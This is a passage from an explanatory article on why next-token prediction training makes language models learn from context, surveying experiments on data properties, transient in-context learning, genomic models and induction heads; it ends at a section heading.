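$H(X \mid s)$ is the randomness left in the text once the source is known, and $I(X; s)$ is the information the text reveals about the source. Over five coin tosses, the expected total of 4.47 bits consists of 3.61 bits of randomness and 0.86 bits for learning the bias. In the codebook, the meanings have no remaining randomness, so all 12 bits are for learning the source.

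A language model trains on many documents, which have some things in common. To describe this, Jeon and colleagues add a quantity $\psi$ for whatever the documents share. For $M$ documents of $T$ tokens each, the average loss then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{H(X \mid s_1, \dots, s_M)}{MT}}_{\text{randomness}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{I(X; \psi)}{MT}}_{\text{learning what documents share}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{I(X_m; s_m \mid \psi)}{T}}_{\text{learning what is particular to one}}$$

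In the codebook example, $\psi$ would include English grammar, the list of eight meanings and the convention that a word keeps its meaning. If learning all this takes a million bits, that is 10 bits per document over 100,000 documents, and a tenth of a bit per document over 10 million. Learning the codebook takes 12 bits in every document, no matter how many other documents the model has trained on, because each has a new codebook.

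Training on more text therefore reduces the loss per document from learning shared knowledge, which the model stores in its weights (in-weights learning), but the model must still learn from context. As that loss shrinks, almost all the remaining avoidable loss comes from adapting too slowly to each document. The analysis assumes an ideal learner that remembers all its training documents and reasons about them perfectly, so it shows what the training loss rewards but not how fast a real model responds to that incentive.

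Jeon and colleagues apply their result to documents from a mixture of $N$ transformers with different weights. Once a learner knows the mixture, identifying which transformer wrote a document adds at most $(\log_2 N)/T$ bits per token. They take this as support for the idea that in-context learning is task recognition, in which the learner identifies a source it already knows. The mathematics does not imply this, because the averaging formula applies equally to a finite list of codebooks and to a continuous range of coins. In the 2001 experiments, one network selected from a list of sixteen functions and another estimated three continuous values, and the training loss rewarded both.

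### Next-token loss as a code length

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) derive the incentive from data compression in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to record an item with predicted probability $p$. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver share a learning method. The sender encodes the first item with an untrained model. Both then train on that item and use the improved model for the second, and so on through the data. The receiver doesn't need a description of the final model because it can rebuild every model from the items it has already decoded.

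The length of the code is the sum of the learner's losses when it predicts each item before seeing it. For a language model, this is the total next-token loss on a text. In the codebook example, two parties who ignore the context need 60 bits to transmit the 20 meanings, while two who learn each word after one exposure need 12.

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a learner with a short code also prefers simple explanations. An explanation can be wrong in two ways. It may fail to fit the examples, or it may fit them with so much needless detail that it predicts the next one badly. An objective that scores a learner only on examples it has already seen cannot detect needless detail, whereas the next-token loss charges for it at the very next item. They connect this to the minimum description length principle, which recommends the model $p$ that minimises

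$$K(p) - \log_2 p(D),$$

where $D$ is the data and $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the model. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, but prequential coding gets round this because it never has to measure a model's complexity directly. The researchers acknowledge that the two criteria are not identical. They also note that the code length leaves out the complexity of the learning method itself, which could in principle have memorised the data. Training on many different datasets is meant to prevent that.

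To test the argument, the researchers trained networks on three kinds of problem, with 10,000 training tasks for each: linear functions of three inputs, sums of sine waves, and a version of the game Mastermind in which the learner infers a secret eight-digit code from the scores of random guesses. One learner had to predict the answer to a new question from the examples in its context. Another, with the same architecture, had to answer a question that was already among those examples. To keep the second learner from simply looking up the answer, the researchers made both networks compress the examples into a short list of numbers before receiving the question.

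The two learners predicted new answers equally well when they had many examples, but when they had few, the learner trained on new questions did better on all three kinds of problem, and its advantage was greater on the harder ones. In a separate test, both learners received 15 noisy points from straight lines and cubic curves. The learner trained only to fit its examples fitted the noise with high-degree polynomials, while the other stayed close to the true curve.

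The comparison supports the claim that predicting unseen items discourages overfitting, but it is weaker evidence for the value of learning early, because one of the learners never had to predict a new item. In a more direct test, Elmoznino and colleagues trained one learner on its predictions throughout each sequence and another only on those in the second half. The second learner, whose loss left out the early predictions, had a longer code and tended less towards simple solutions, as expected from the sum over positions.

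The preference for simplicity may also come partly from the training tasks. In the polynomial test, the training functions were either all straight lines or all at most cubic, so a good learner applying the averaging formula would already expect a low degree. If the tasks had been complicated curves, the same loss would have rewarded a learner for expecting those. Next-token prediction adds a reason to use knowledge about which functions to expect, which the other learner could have acquired from the same tasks but did not use.

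### The theorem behind "inevitable"

Riechers and colleagues make the strongest claim for the incentive premise, calling in-context learning "a mathematically inevitable consequence" of successfully minimising next-token loss. In their proof, the average loss at each position $t$ has a floor, $h_t$, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the exact statistics of the training data. A model reaches this floor only if its predictions at that position match those statistics. No position can go below its floor to make up for a higher loss at another, so a model with the lowest possible total loss must reach the floor at every position.

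The remaining step is to show that the floor falls as the context grows. It never rises if the data are stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same wherever one starts reading. A predictor with ten tokens of context can ignore the oldest and do as well as a predictor with nine, so the extra token cannot make the best prediction worse on average. Real documents are only roughly stationary. For example, a standard copyright notice at the top of a file is easier to predict than the text below it.

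The theorem allows the floor to stay flat, and for some data it does. Riechers and colleagues calculated the floor for a series of artificial processes and trained small transformers on each.

| Process | Rule | Best loss as the context grows |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | The same coin produces every sequence | Constant, because context cannot help |
| Golden Mean | Two 1s never occur in a row | Reaches its lowest value after one token |
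| 5-3 Golden Mean | A similar restriction with a longer reach | Reaches its lowest value after five tokens |
| Even process | The number of 1s between two 0s is always even | Approaches its lowest value exponentially |
| Bag of many coins | Each sequence uses a newly drawn coin | Excess roughly halves when the context doubles |

The biased coin and the bag of coins differ only in whether the bias changes between sequences. If every sequence comes from the same coin, training can store its bias in the weights, and earlier tosses then don't help predict the next one. If each sequence has its own coin, the weights can't store its bias in advance, so the model has to estimate it from the context.

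In each case, the transformers' loss at every position approached the calculated curve as training went on. The models were tiny by current standards, with two to five layers and a context of 100 tokens. They also needed a special marker at the start of each sequence. Without it, transformers trained on the bag of coins did not come close to the floor at the first few positions.

Another of their processes imitates documents about two different characters. Each sequence mixes filler words with only one name, either Mr. Wonka or Mr. Dursley. The first time "Mr." appears, the model can only guess which name follows, but after that it can get the name from the context. A transformer and a recurrent network both learned to do this, with almost identical losses at each position. This supports the claim that the incentive comes from the objective and the data, since the two architectures must store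 and retrieve the name differently.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, "in-context learning" broadly means better predictions from more context, which can come from applying a fixed rule. In the Golden Mean process, for example, a 1 never follows another 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely otherwise, the lowest possible loss is 0.92 bits on the first token and 0.67 bits on every later one. A model can achieve this improvement by checking whether the last token was a 1 and applying the rule stored in its weights, without learning anything new about the sequence. The theorem therefore does not establish that a language model will learn a new task from a prompt. For that, the training text must contain sources that vary between documents in the right ways.

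It also applies only to data like the training data. As Riechers and colleagues note, a model can have the lowest possible loss and still behave arbitrarily on a context that never occurs in training, because its predictions there don't affect the loss. Elmoznino and colleagues found a practical example when they gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the rules of their Mastermind problem and a growing number of scored guesses. Its predictions were worse than those of a much smaller network trained on Mastermind, and worse than predicting each score in proportion to how often it had appeared so far. The prompt told GPT-4o to reply with just two digits, so it could not write out any reasoning.

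The other condition is that the loss is close to its minimum. Some architectures prevent this. The feedforward network of Santoro and colleagues had the same incentive as the networks it was compared with, but no memory in which to keep earlier labels. Architecture also matters among more capable models. Of the networks that Elmoznino and colleagues compared, only a transformer without the compression step did well on Mastermind. On sequences from hidden Markov models, however, it did worse than Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state instead of using all its earlier inputs directly. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving between unseen states with fixed probabilities and producing a symbol at each step.

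### When averaging is too costly

The best predictor has to weigh every source that could have produced the text, which may take more computation than a model has. Sometimes a short summary of the context can replace the full calculation. For the coin, there are infinitely many possible biases, but a model needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses. For the codebook, there are 4,096 possibilities, but a model needs only the meanings it has already seen. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, studied a problem in which the possibilities are harder to summarise.

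They built 12,288 hidden Markov models, each with 20 hidden states and 50 possible symbols, from a shared set of parts. They then trained transformers of four sizes, from 1.1 to 25 million weights, on sequences of 200 symbols and tested them on sequences from hidden Markov models held out of training. Because they could calculate the Bayesian prediction exactly, they could measure how far each transformer's prediction was from it at every position.

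The transformers matched the ideal predictor at the very start, fell behind it for a stretch of short contexts, and then steadily closed most of the gap. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that a transformer can memorise symbol frequencies for the first few predictions. Memorisation soon stops working because there are 50 possible sequences of one symbol, 2,500 of two and 125,000 of three. In the stretch where the transformers fell behind, many sources still fit the text, and a transformer has to average over them with roughly the same amount of computation it uses later, when only one plausible source remains. The gap was smaller for larger transformers, but it did not disappear at any size.

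The shortfall occurs in short contexts, where few-shot learning has to work. Gagnon and colleagues also trained on sequences of random length between 1 and 200, which strengthens the incentive to learn early by giving early predictions more weight in the loss, but the results did not improve significantly. This suggests that the obstacle in their experiment was the difficulty of the calculation, not a lack of reward for early learning. The transformers still learned from context, but not as well as the ideal learner.

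To use less compute than the full average requires, the researchers trained a second network to propose a few plausible sources, and averaged the predictions for those alone. With five proposals, the smallest transformer did about as well as an ordinary one with 6.3 million weights, and more proposals improved it further. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out the size of the second network, which the researchers deliberately made large. For the transformer with 25 million weights, the method was worse than ordinary prediction however many proposals it used. Language models are thousands of times larger than these transformers, but natural language also has far more possible sources than 12,288, so the experiment does not show how large the gap is in practice.

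### How close to the minimum is close enough

We can use the divergence formula to work out how low the loss must be before a model has to use a particular pattern. On the codebook document, a model that ignores the context has an expected loss 48 bits higher than the best predictor's. Any model whose expected loss is less than 48 bits above this minimum must therefore use the context to some extent.

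But 48 bits may be a small part of the total loss. If each training document has a minimum loss of 3,000 bits, or about 3 bits for each of a thousand tokens, ignoring a codebook raises the loss on the document that contains it by 1.6%. If only one document in a thousand contains a codebook, the average training loss rises by 0.0016%, and a model could come very close to the minimum without ever learning an invented word from context. The incentive to learn such words still exists, but it is a thousand times weaker than if every document contained a codebook.

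## What the training data must contain

Next-token prediction rewards learning from context only when a text contains a pattern that meets three conditions. The pattern must vary between texts, because otherwise training can store it in the weights. It must recur within a text, so that learning it improves later predictions. And the model must not already predict it well from its weights, as it does with a stock phrase that occurs in thousands of documents.

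### New codebooks and reused codebooks

A longer version of the codebook example shows what each kind of training data rewards. Suppose every document uses 20 invented words five times each, and each word still has one of eight meanings. A model must then predict 100 meanings per document, and there are $8^{20}$ possible codebooks, about a billion billion. The table gives the expected total loss in bits for a model that uses only its weights, for one that learns each word from its first use, and for the best possible predictor.

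| Codebooks in the training documents | Weights only | Word by word from context | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one in every document | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A new one in every document | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| One of 4,096, reused at random | about 300 | 60 | 12 |

Training can store a codebook in the weights if all documents share it, as with the single biased coin of Riechers and colleagues. When every document has a new codebook, as with their bag of coins, a model can learn the codebook only from the context.

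When documents reuse codebooks from a pool of 4,096, training favors task recognition, in which the model uses the first few words of a document to work out which stored codebook applies. Storing all 4,096 takes about 246,000 bits, which is little for a modern network. After five or six different words, usually only one codebook still fits, and the model can then predict the other meanings before their first use. This lowers the loss by 48 bits per document compared with learning word by word, so the model with the lowest training loss is one that recognizes codebooks. That model fails on a codebook from outside the pool, which a word-by-word learner would handle as easily as any other.

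The size of the pool affects both the number of bits saved and the storage required. With $2^{50}$ codebooks, recognising the right one would save only 10 bits per document, and storing them all would take about eight million gigabytes.

Repetition matters just as much. If each invented word appeared only once per document, a model's loss on new codebooks would be 60 bits whether or not it learned from context.

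### Rare characters that appear in clusters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied properties of the training data one at a time, using Omniglot's handwritten characters in place of words. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, whereas Santoro and colleagues' earlier work had reshuffled the labels in every episode. The network could therefore either store the labels in its weights or use the label of a matching image in the context.

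Some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the same items came in clusters. In these, three of the eight images showed the same character as the query. Another character also appeared three times, so the network could not just give the most common label. The other sequences contained characters chosen at random, so their context was rarely useful.

Two tests then showed which strategy the network had learned. The first used characters that were not in the training data. The context contained four examples each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random, so the network could only learn the answer from the context, and guessing would be right half the time. The second test used characters from training with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context, so the network had to rely on its weights.

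The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the network learned from context and the worse it did when relying on its weights. Training on more characters had the same effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when the researchers made 12,800 by rotating and flipping the originals. Some of that last gain may have come from symmetrical characters, which look the same after a flip but get a different label, making their labels harder to predict from the weights.

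Chan and colleagues also tested less predictable labels directly, by giving each character several possible labels and picking one at random for each sequence. Similarly, a word such as "bank" has several meanings but usually keeps one within a document. This change increased in-context learning too. Using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one fixed image also increased it, even though this made matching images harder, as it made storing the labels harder still.

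The researchers applied the loss only to the label of the final query, as in the synchronous-label setting. The results therefore support the data premise, but they don't show whether a loss at every position helps.

The transformer was necessary in this setup. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs of the same depth and size never rose above chance on new characters across many training settings. They were also worse at in-weights learning, so a preference for that strategy does not explain their failure. LSTMs had learned from context in the experiments of Santoro and colleagues, where reshuffled labels prevented the networks from relying on memorized ones.

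### Common words and rare words

Language models do both kinds of learning, while most of the networks above did one at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues got both by making some characters much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the item with frequency rank $x$ has a probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, all items are equally common. With $\alpha = 1$ and 12,800 characters, the most common character makes up about 10% of occurrences, the top ten make up 29%, and the thousandth makes up 0.01%.

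At $\alpha = 1$, the transformer stored the labels of the ten most common characters in its weights and still learned new characters from context. With less skew it stored almost nothing in its weights, and with more it lost the ability to learn from context. It did not memorise the rare characters at any level of skew. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence, since the best value depends on the training setup.

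### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies the equivalent of reused codebooks with a numerical problem. A task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. At each step the transformer receives eight random numbers $x$ and predicts $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$. It then receives the true $y$ and the next $x$. Each sequence has 16 steps with the same $w$. Unlike Chan and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues applied the loss (squared error) to every prediction, so their experiment has both the delayed feedback and the sum over positions.

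For training, they drew a fixed pool of tasks and reused them. The predictor with the lowest expected training loss is the weighted average described earlier, taken over this pool, so it can never settle on a task far from those in it. For tasks drawn afresh from the whole range of possibilities, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples directly while keeping the estimated numbers small:

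$$\hat{w} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the examples so far, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. Since both predictors have exact formulas, the researchers could compare the transformer with each of them.

| Tasks in the training pool | What the transformer did |
|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Matched the average over the pool, and did badly on new tasks |
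| 1,024 to 16,384 | Fell between the two predictors, and moved towards recall with more data per task |
| 32,768 and more | Came close to ridge regression on new tasks, and closer still with more data per task |

The effect of extra data reverses at the threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. In the basic run, the transformer processed 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 tasks it trained on each one about 3,900 times. Further training on the same tasks still improved its performance on new ones, even though one would expect so much repetition to favour recall.

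This result complicates the argument from incentives. For any finite pool, averaging over the pool's tasks minimises the training loss. Above the threshold, the transformer's loss was higher than this minimum, so its ability to solve new tasks depended on training not reaching it. The advantage of averaging does shrink as the pool grows, because its predictions approach those of ridge regression, but the transformer came close to ridge regression with a much smaller pool. The transformer also beat a version of the pool average that the researchers had blurred as favourably as possible, so an imprecise memory of the tasks cannot fully explain its success.

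Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process implicitly favors the general method, but they don't identify it. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold but also somewhat reduced accuracy. Greater capacity raised the threshold, at least among small networks. A transformer with half as many layers and half the width had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider increased that number. This fits the idea that a network with less room for storing tasks has to learn a general method when there are fewer of them.

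The threshold grew only slowly as the tasks became more complex. It was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for lists of 8 numbers, $2^{15}$ for lists of 16 and $2^{16}$ for lists of 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list. This is encouraging for language models, because no training corpus could cover every task a user might set. But nobody has a good way to count the tasks in a text corpus, so the thresholds can't be used to work out how many tasks a language model's training data must contain.

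### In-context learning that fades

Below the threshold, the small transformers in the regression experiment first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it as they came to rely on the stored tasks. This reversal came later with larger pools, taking roughly twice as long when the number of tasks quadrupled.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found the same reversal with Omniglot characters. They made every training sequence bursty, so the context always contained the answer, and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as Chan and colleagues had. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the decline in in-context learning.

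The loss can still fall when both strategies give the right answer, because it depends on the probability of that answer and not just on whether it ranks first. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.99% lowers the loss from 0.0145 bits to 0.00014. Singh and colleagues suggest that looking up a label in the context always leaves a little probability on wrong answers, because a transformer's attention gives some weight to items that do not match. Using stored labels could avoid this, but the researchers did not test the conjecture.

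The researchers had better evidence that the two strategies, using the weights and using the context, compete for space inside the network. In wider networks, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. To find out why, they trained other networks on data on which only one strategy would work. Extra width consistently helped the networks that had to use their weights, but not those that had to use the context. The most likely explanation is therefore that wider networks had more room for both strategies. Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect.

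The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. At moderate strengths it stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the experiments ran, but at higher strengths the fading returned. The researchers infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than storing thousands of labels. Regularising the image encoder, or the layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts, helped, but regularising only the attention layers did not. However, the regularised networks learned little or nothing in their weights.

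Changes to the data delayed the fading without preventing it. With the total fixed at 256,000 image–label pairs, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave stronger and longer-lasting in-context learning than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. A Zipfian skew with an exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the fall of in-context learning, which never appeared with an exponent of 2. When the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, in-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner. That dataset was smaller, with 3,200 classes of five tokens each.

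### A hybrid strategy

A later study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, gives a different picture of what replaces in-context learning. They trained much simpler transformers, with two attention layers, on sequences of two labelled characters and a query. When they swapped the two labels in the context, the network followed the swapped labels early in training, but late in training it gave the label it had learned for the query character.

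The final network had stored which label belonged to which character, but it could produce a label only by finding it in the context and copying it. The researchers call this "context-constrained in-weights learning", as opposed to pure in-weights learning. The network's accuracy was 98.7% when the correct label appeared in the context next to the wrong image, but little better than chance when the label was missing from the context.

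The hybrid strategy and ordinary in-context learning share the second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it. To switch from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy, the network only has to change its first layer, which stops connecting each label with the image just before it. To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into versions of the network saved earlier. Except for those saved at the very beginning of training, these versions behaved almost as they had before.

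This also offers an explanation, which the 2023 study lacked, for why in-context learning appears at all if training eventually replaces it. In this setup, in-context learning could not develop quickly on its own. It depended on the shared second layer, which the slowly growing hybrid strategy helped to build. Singh and colleagues called this relationship "coopetition", a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

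They also found that in-context learning persisted when the context contained the same drawing as the query. The original sequences had used a different drawing of the same character. Using the same drawing removed the hybrid strategy's long-run advantage.

### How stored knowledge weakens the incentive

The fading experiments show that the incentive to use the context for a given token can almost vanish during training, even though the objective stays the same. If a model would give the correct token a probability $q$ without using the relevant part of the context, using it can reduce the loss on that token by at most $-\log_2 q$ bits. For an unknown codebook word, $q = 1/8$ and the maximum reduction is 3 bits. If training raises $q$ to 99%, the maximum falls to 0.0145 bits.

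How long the incentive to learn from context lasts depends on the training data. In the Omniglot experiments, the same characters recurred with the same labels, so with enough training the model could store them all in its weights. But in the analysis by Jeon and colleagues, each document contains information of its own, which a model still has to learn however much it has stored about the others. Text contains plenty of this information, such as the names in a new story or the notation in a new proof. The incentive should last for these details and weaken for facts and phrases that many documents share.

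Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that small language models could lose in-context learning if trained for very long. They ran no experiments on large language models and noted that nobody had documented such a loss in one. One reason may be that language has a huge number of rare items and a Zipfian skew, both of which delayed the loss in their experiments.

### Parallel phrases in ordinary text

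The experiments so far used artificial sequences, in which the researchers decided what would recur. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring patterns in real web text and measured the effect of destroying them. They define a parallel structure as a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. One of their examples is a medical article that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". A model that has processed the first phrase can better predict that the second will end with a year.

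To find such pairs automatically, the researchers used the smallest GPT-2 model. They adjusted its weights by one training step on the earlier phrase and checked how much this raised the probability of the last token of the later one. If $w$ are the original weights and $w'$ the adjusted ones, the strength of the pair is

$$\log p(x_{\text{later}} \mid c_{\text{later}}; w') - \log p(x_{\text{later}} \mid c_{\text{later}}; w),$$

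where $x$ is the last token of a phrase and $c$ is the text before it. A large value means that practice on one phrase helps with the other, as it would if both were examples of the same task. For speed, the researchers made the adjustment on batches of 128 earlier phrases at once. The two phrases of a strong pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so the patterns were not confined to neighbouring sentences.

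They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each strong pair with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on clean text, on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions, and on text in which they had broken other long-range connections. They tested all the models on nine few-shot tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the last word of a list, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The scores are in percentage points above chance.

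| Training text | 345 million weights | 744 million | 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Parallel structures broken | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| Other long-range connections broken | 28.1 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

Breaking the parallel structures reduced the models' few-shot accuracy above chance by an average of 51% across four model sizes, while random damage reduced it by 1.5%. The smallest model, which the table leaves out, raises the average drop, and the drops for the two largest were 37% and 38%. Random damage slightly improved the two largest models' scores, so their drop relative to that control was about 42%.

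The damage could have made the models worse at the tasks themselves rather than at learning them from a prompt. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. The models trained on broken parallel structures then did about as well as those trained on randomly damaged text (62.4% against 62.1% for the largest models). They could still learn the tasks through changes to their weights, so the damage had specifically impaired learning from a prompt.

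This is the most direct evidence for the data premise in real text, but it comes from models that could already learn from context. Chen and colleagues started with such models because training from scratch would have been too expensive. To make the models unlearn this ability, they trained them further on text with random tokens exactly where context had been useful, which penalised the models for relying on it. The experiment therefore shows that few-shot learning depends on these patterns continuing to hold, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns produced the ability in the first place. The models were also small by current standards, and the tasks were simple.

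### Exact repetition

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* that exact repetitions are an especially important kind of parallel structure. They counted repeated sequences of 10, 15 and 20 tokens in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, and found an average of between 1.5 and 25 repetitions per 2,048-token window, depending on the collection and the length of the sequence. A Wikipedia list of centaurs shows how a document can resemble a set of worked examples. Entry after entry gives a name and then reports that the centaur attended Pirithous' wedding, fought against the Lapiths, and fled or died.

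The researchers tested repetition with images, using a setup close to that of Chan and colleagues and again computing the loss only on the final label. In some training sequences the context contained other images from the query's class, and in others it contained the query image itself. Exact copies gave higher accuracy on new Omniglot characters and reduced the fading. One copy was enough, but one different image of the same character was not. On three harder collections, of everyday objects, animals and textures, networks learned from context only when the training sequences included exact copies.

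According to Bratulić and colleagues, exact copies help because they let a network learn one skill at a time. To use the context, the network must find the earlier image that matches the query, and it must have connected that image with its label. Neither skill lowers the loss without the other, so a network that has neither gains little by starting to learn one. An exact copy makes matching trivial, so the network can learn to connect images with labels first. Sequences with and without exact copies both provide an incentive for in-context learning, but the copies make it easier to learn.

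The paper describes burstiness as inessential because one copy can replace a cluster of similar images. Clusters are inessential, but a single copy is still a recurrence, so the premise that the training data must contain recurring items still holds. The finding also agrees with the 2025 result of Singh and colleagues, in which using the same drawing made in-context learning last. However, Bratulić and colleagues still saw in-context learning fade in a smaller, three-layer network despite the copies.

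In-context learning also depended on how hard it was to store the labels. Networks that failed to learn from context with 200 characters began to do so when the researchers gave the query's character a wrong label in 20% of the sequences, keeping that label consistent within each bursty sequence. This made stored labels unreliable, but the labels in the context still predicted the answer. An image encoder that had already learned to recognise objects made storing the labels easy, and in-context learning did not appear.

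The researchers tried both measures on recordings of brain activity, which are much noisier than images. The networks had to classify recordings from three unfamiliar datasets, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. With clusters alone, they scored between 33% and 34%. Adding wrong labels and exact copies raised the scores to 38%, 40% and 48%, which is clearly better but still modest.

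These experiments do not show how much exact repetition in text contributes to few-shot learning. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it is only part of the explanation. When they left exact repetitions intact and broke only the other parallel structures, few-shot accuracy fell by 38%. The ability to copy the input fell by 82%, even though copying seems to need only repetition.

### In-context learning from DNA

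All the real data so far came from human language or from images arranged to imitate it. If in-context learning needs something peculiar to language, a model trained on other sequences should not be able to learn in context. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested this with Evo2, a family of models that predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. They compared Evo2 with Qwen3, which is trained on text, using only versions that had no later training on instructions. The largest Evo2 and Qwen3 models they used took similar amounts of computation to train.

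The researchers needed tasks that could be written in both DNA letters and digits, so they wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. Some rules reverse the string or flip every bit, and others combine two such steps. Two random DNA letters stood for 0 and 1 in Evo2's prompts, and two random digits did in Qwen3's. With A for 0 and C for 1, the rule that flips every bit turns ACACCCAA into CACAAACC. Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string, and the model had to get all eight symbols of the output right.

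Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples in both families. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights passed 40%, while the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights approached 35%. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples, and all the models overtook it. The models must therefore have used the relation between inputs and outputs, at least for some rules.

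The Evo2 and Qwen3 model families both did best on rules whose output depends on few bits of the input, and were nearly perfect when the output was always the same. But they differed on other rules. Evo2's largest model copied the input correctly in five of eight trials (62.5%), against one of eight (12.5%) for Qwen3's largest, which did better at rules that involve counting ones and zeros. These figures are rough because there were only eight trials for each combination of rule and number of examples.

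As Breslow and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not show that Evo2 is the better learner. Evo2 trained entirely on long sequences of a few repeated symbols, which the prompts closely resemble, and its architecture was designed for long DNA sequences. Qwen3 had seen little text of this kind. The prompts also ran the examples together without arrows or line breaks, and Qwen3 copies its input easily when these are added. Its scores improved enormously when the prompts used actual zeros and ones, but it may then have been drawing on computer code in its training data. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof of in-context learning in Evo2.

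In-context learning in models trained on DNA counts against any account that makes grammar, word meaning or human communication necessary for it. The structure of the data may still matter, because DNA is full of repeated stretches and recurring motifs that may supply the same kind of practice as parallel phrases in text. Breslow and colleagues note that language and genomes may share the properties that matter, but they could not tell which properties those are because they tested models that were already trained and did not vary the training data. Identifying those properties would take an experiment like the one by Chen and colleagues, with the repeats in the DNA broken up before training.

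## What trained models do with each revealed token

On suitable data, a model can lower its loss by learning from context, but the mechanism premise also requires training to find a model that does so. Such a model could use a revealed token in several ways. Suppose a document has just defined the invented word "dax" by writing "dax (river)", and the model had given "river" a probability of 1/8.

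The model could copy the earlier answer, predicting "river" when "dax (" comes up again because "river" followed it last time. It could update its estimate of the source, for example by ruling out every stored codebook in which "dax" has another meaning, which also changes its predictions for other words. Or it could correct an internal predictor, a rule that turns inputs into predictions, by an amount that depends on how wrong the last prediction was. All three need the delayed answer, so any of them would satisfy the mechanism premise, but only the third uses the answer as an error signal.

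Belief updating and error correction can give identical results. For the coin of unknown bias, let $p$ be the best probability for heads after $n$ tosses, and let $x$ be 1 if the next toss lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The Bayesian rule given earlier is then equivalent to

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \frac{x - p}{n + 3}.$$

The first head moves $p$ from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, as before. A network that makes these predictions might be counting heads and tosses, or it might be correcting a running estimate by its error. Both methods give the same predictions, so to tell them apart researchers have to look inside the network, alter it, or change what training rewards.

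### Copying with an induction head

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads. These heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token so far and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Most transformers also have MLPs, sub-networks that process each position separately.

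An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Take the text "Mira Voss laughed. Mira", with each word as one token:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Voss" now holds the information that "Mira" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Mira" compares the current token with these records. The record at "Voss" matches, so that position gets most of the attention.
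3. The head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "Voss" as the next token.

When "Mira" first appeared, nothing in the text indicated the surname, which the next token then revealed. The previous-token head links the surname to "Mira", just as the networks of Santoro and colleagues had to link each label to the previous image. But these steps don't depend on what the model predicted the first time. The model would copy "Voss" in the same way whether it had given the name a probability of 90% or one in a million.

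Copying can also be wrong. In "The kettle boiled and the kettle whistled", an induction head would favour "boiled" after the second "kettle". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of error in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. As the models developed induction heads, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A head can avoid some of these errors by matching several recent tokens instead of one. Predicting the meanings of the invented words also requires this, since every meaning follows the same opening bracket.

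### An abrupt change early in training

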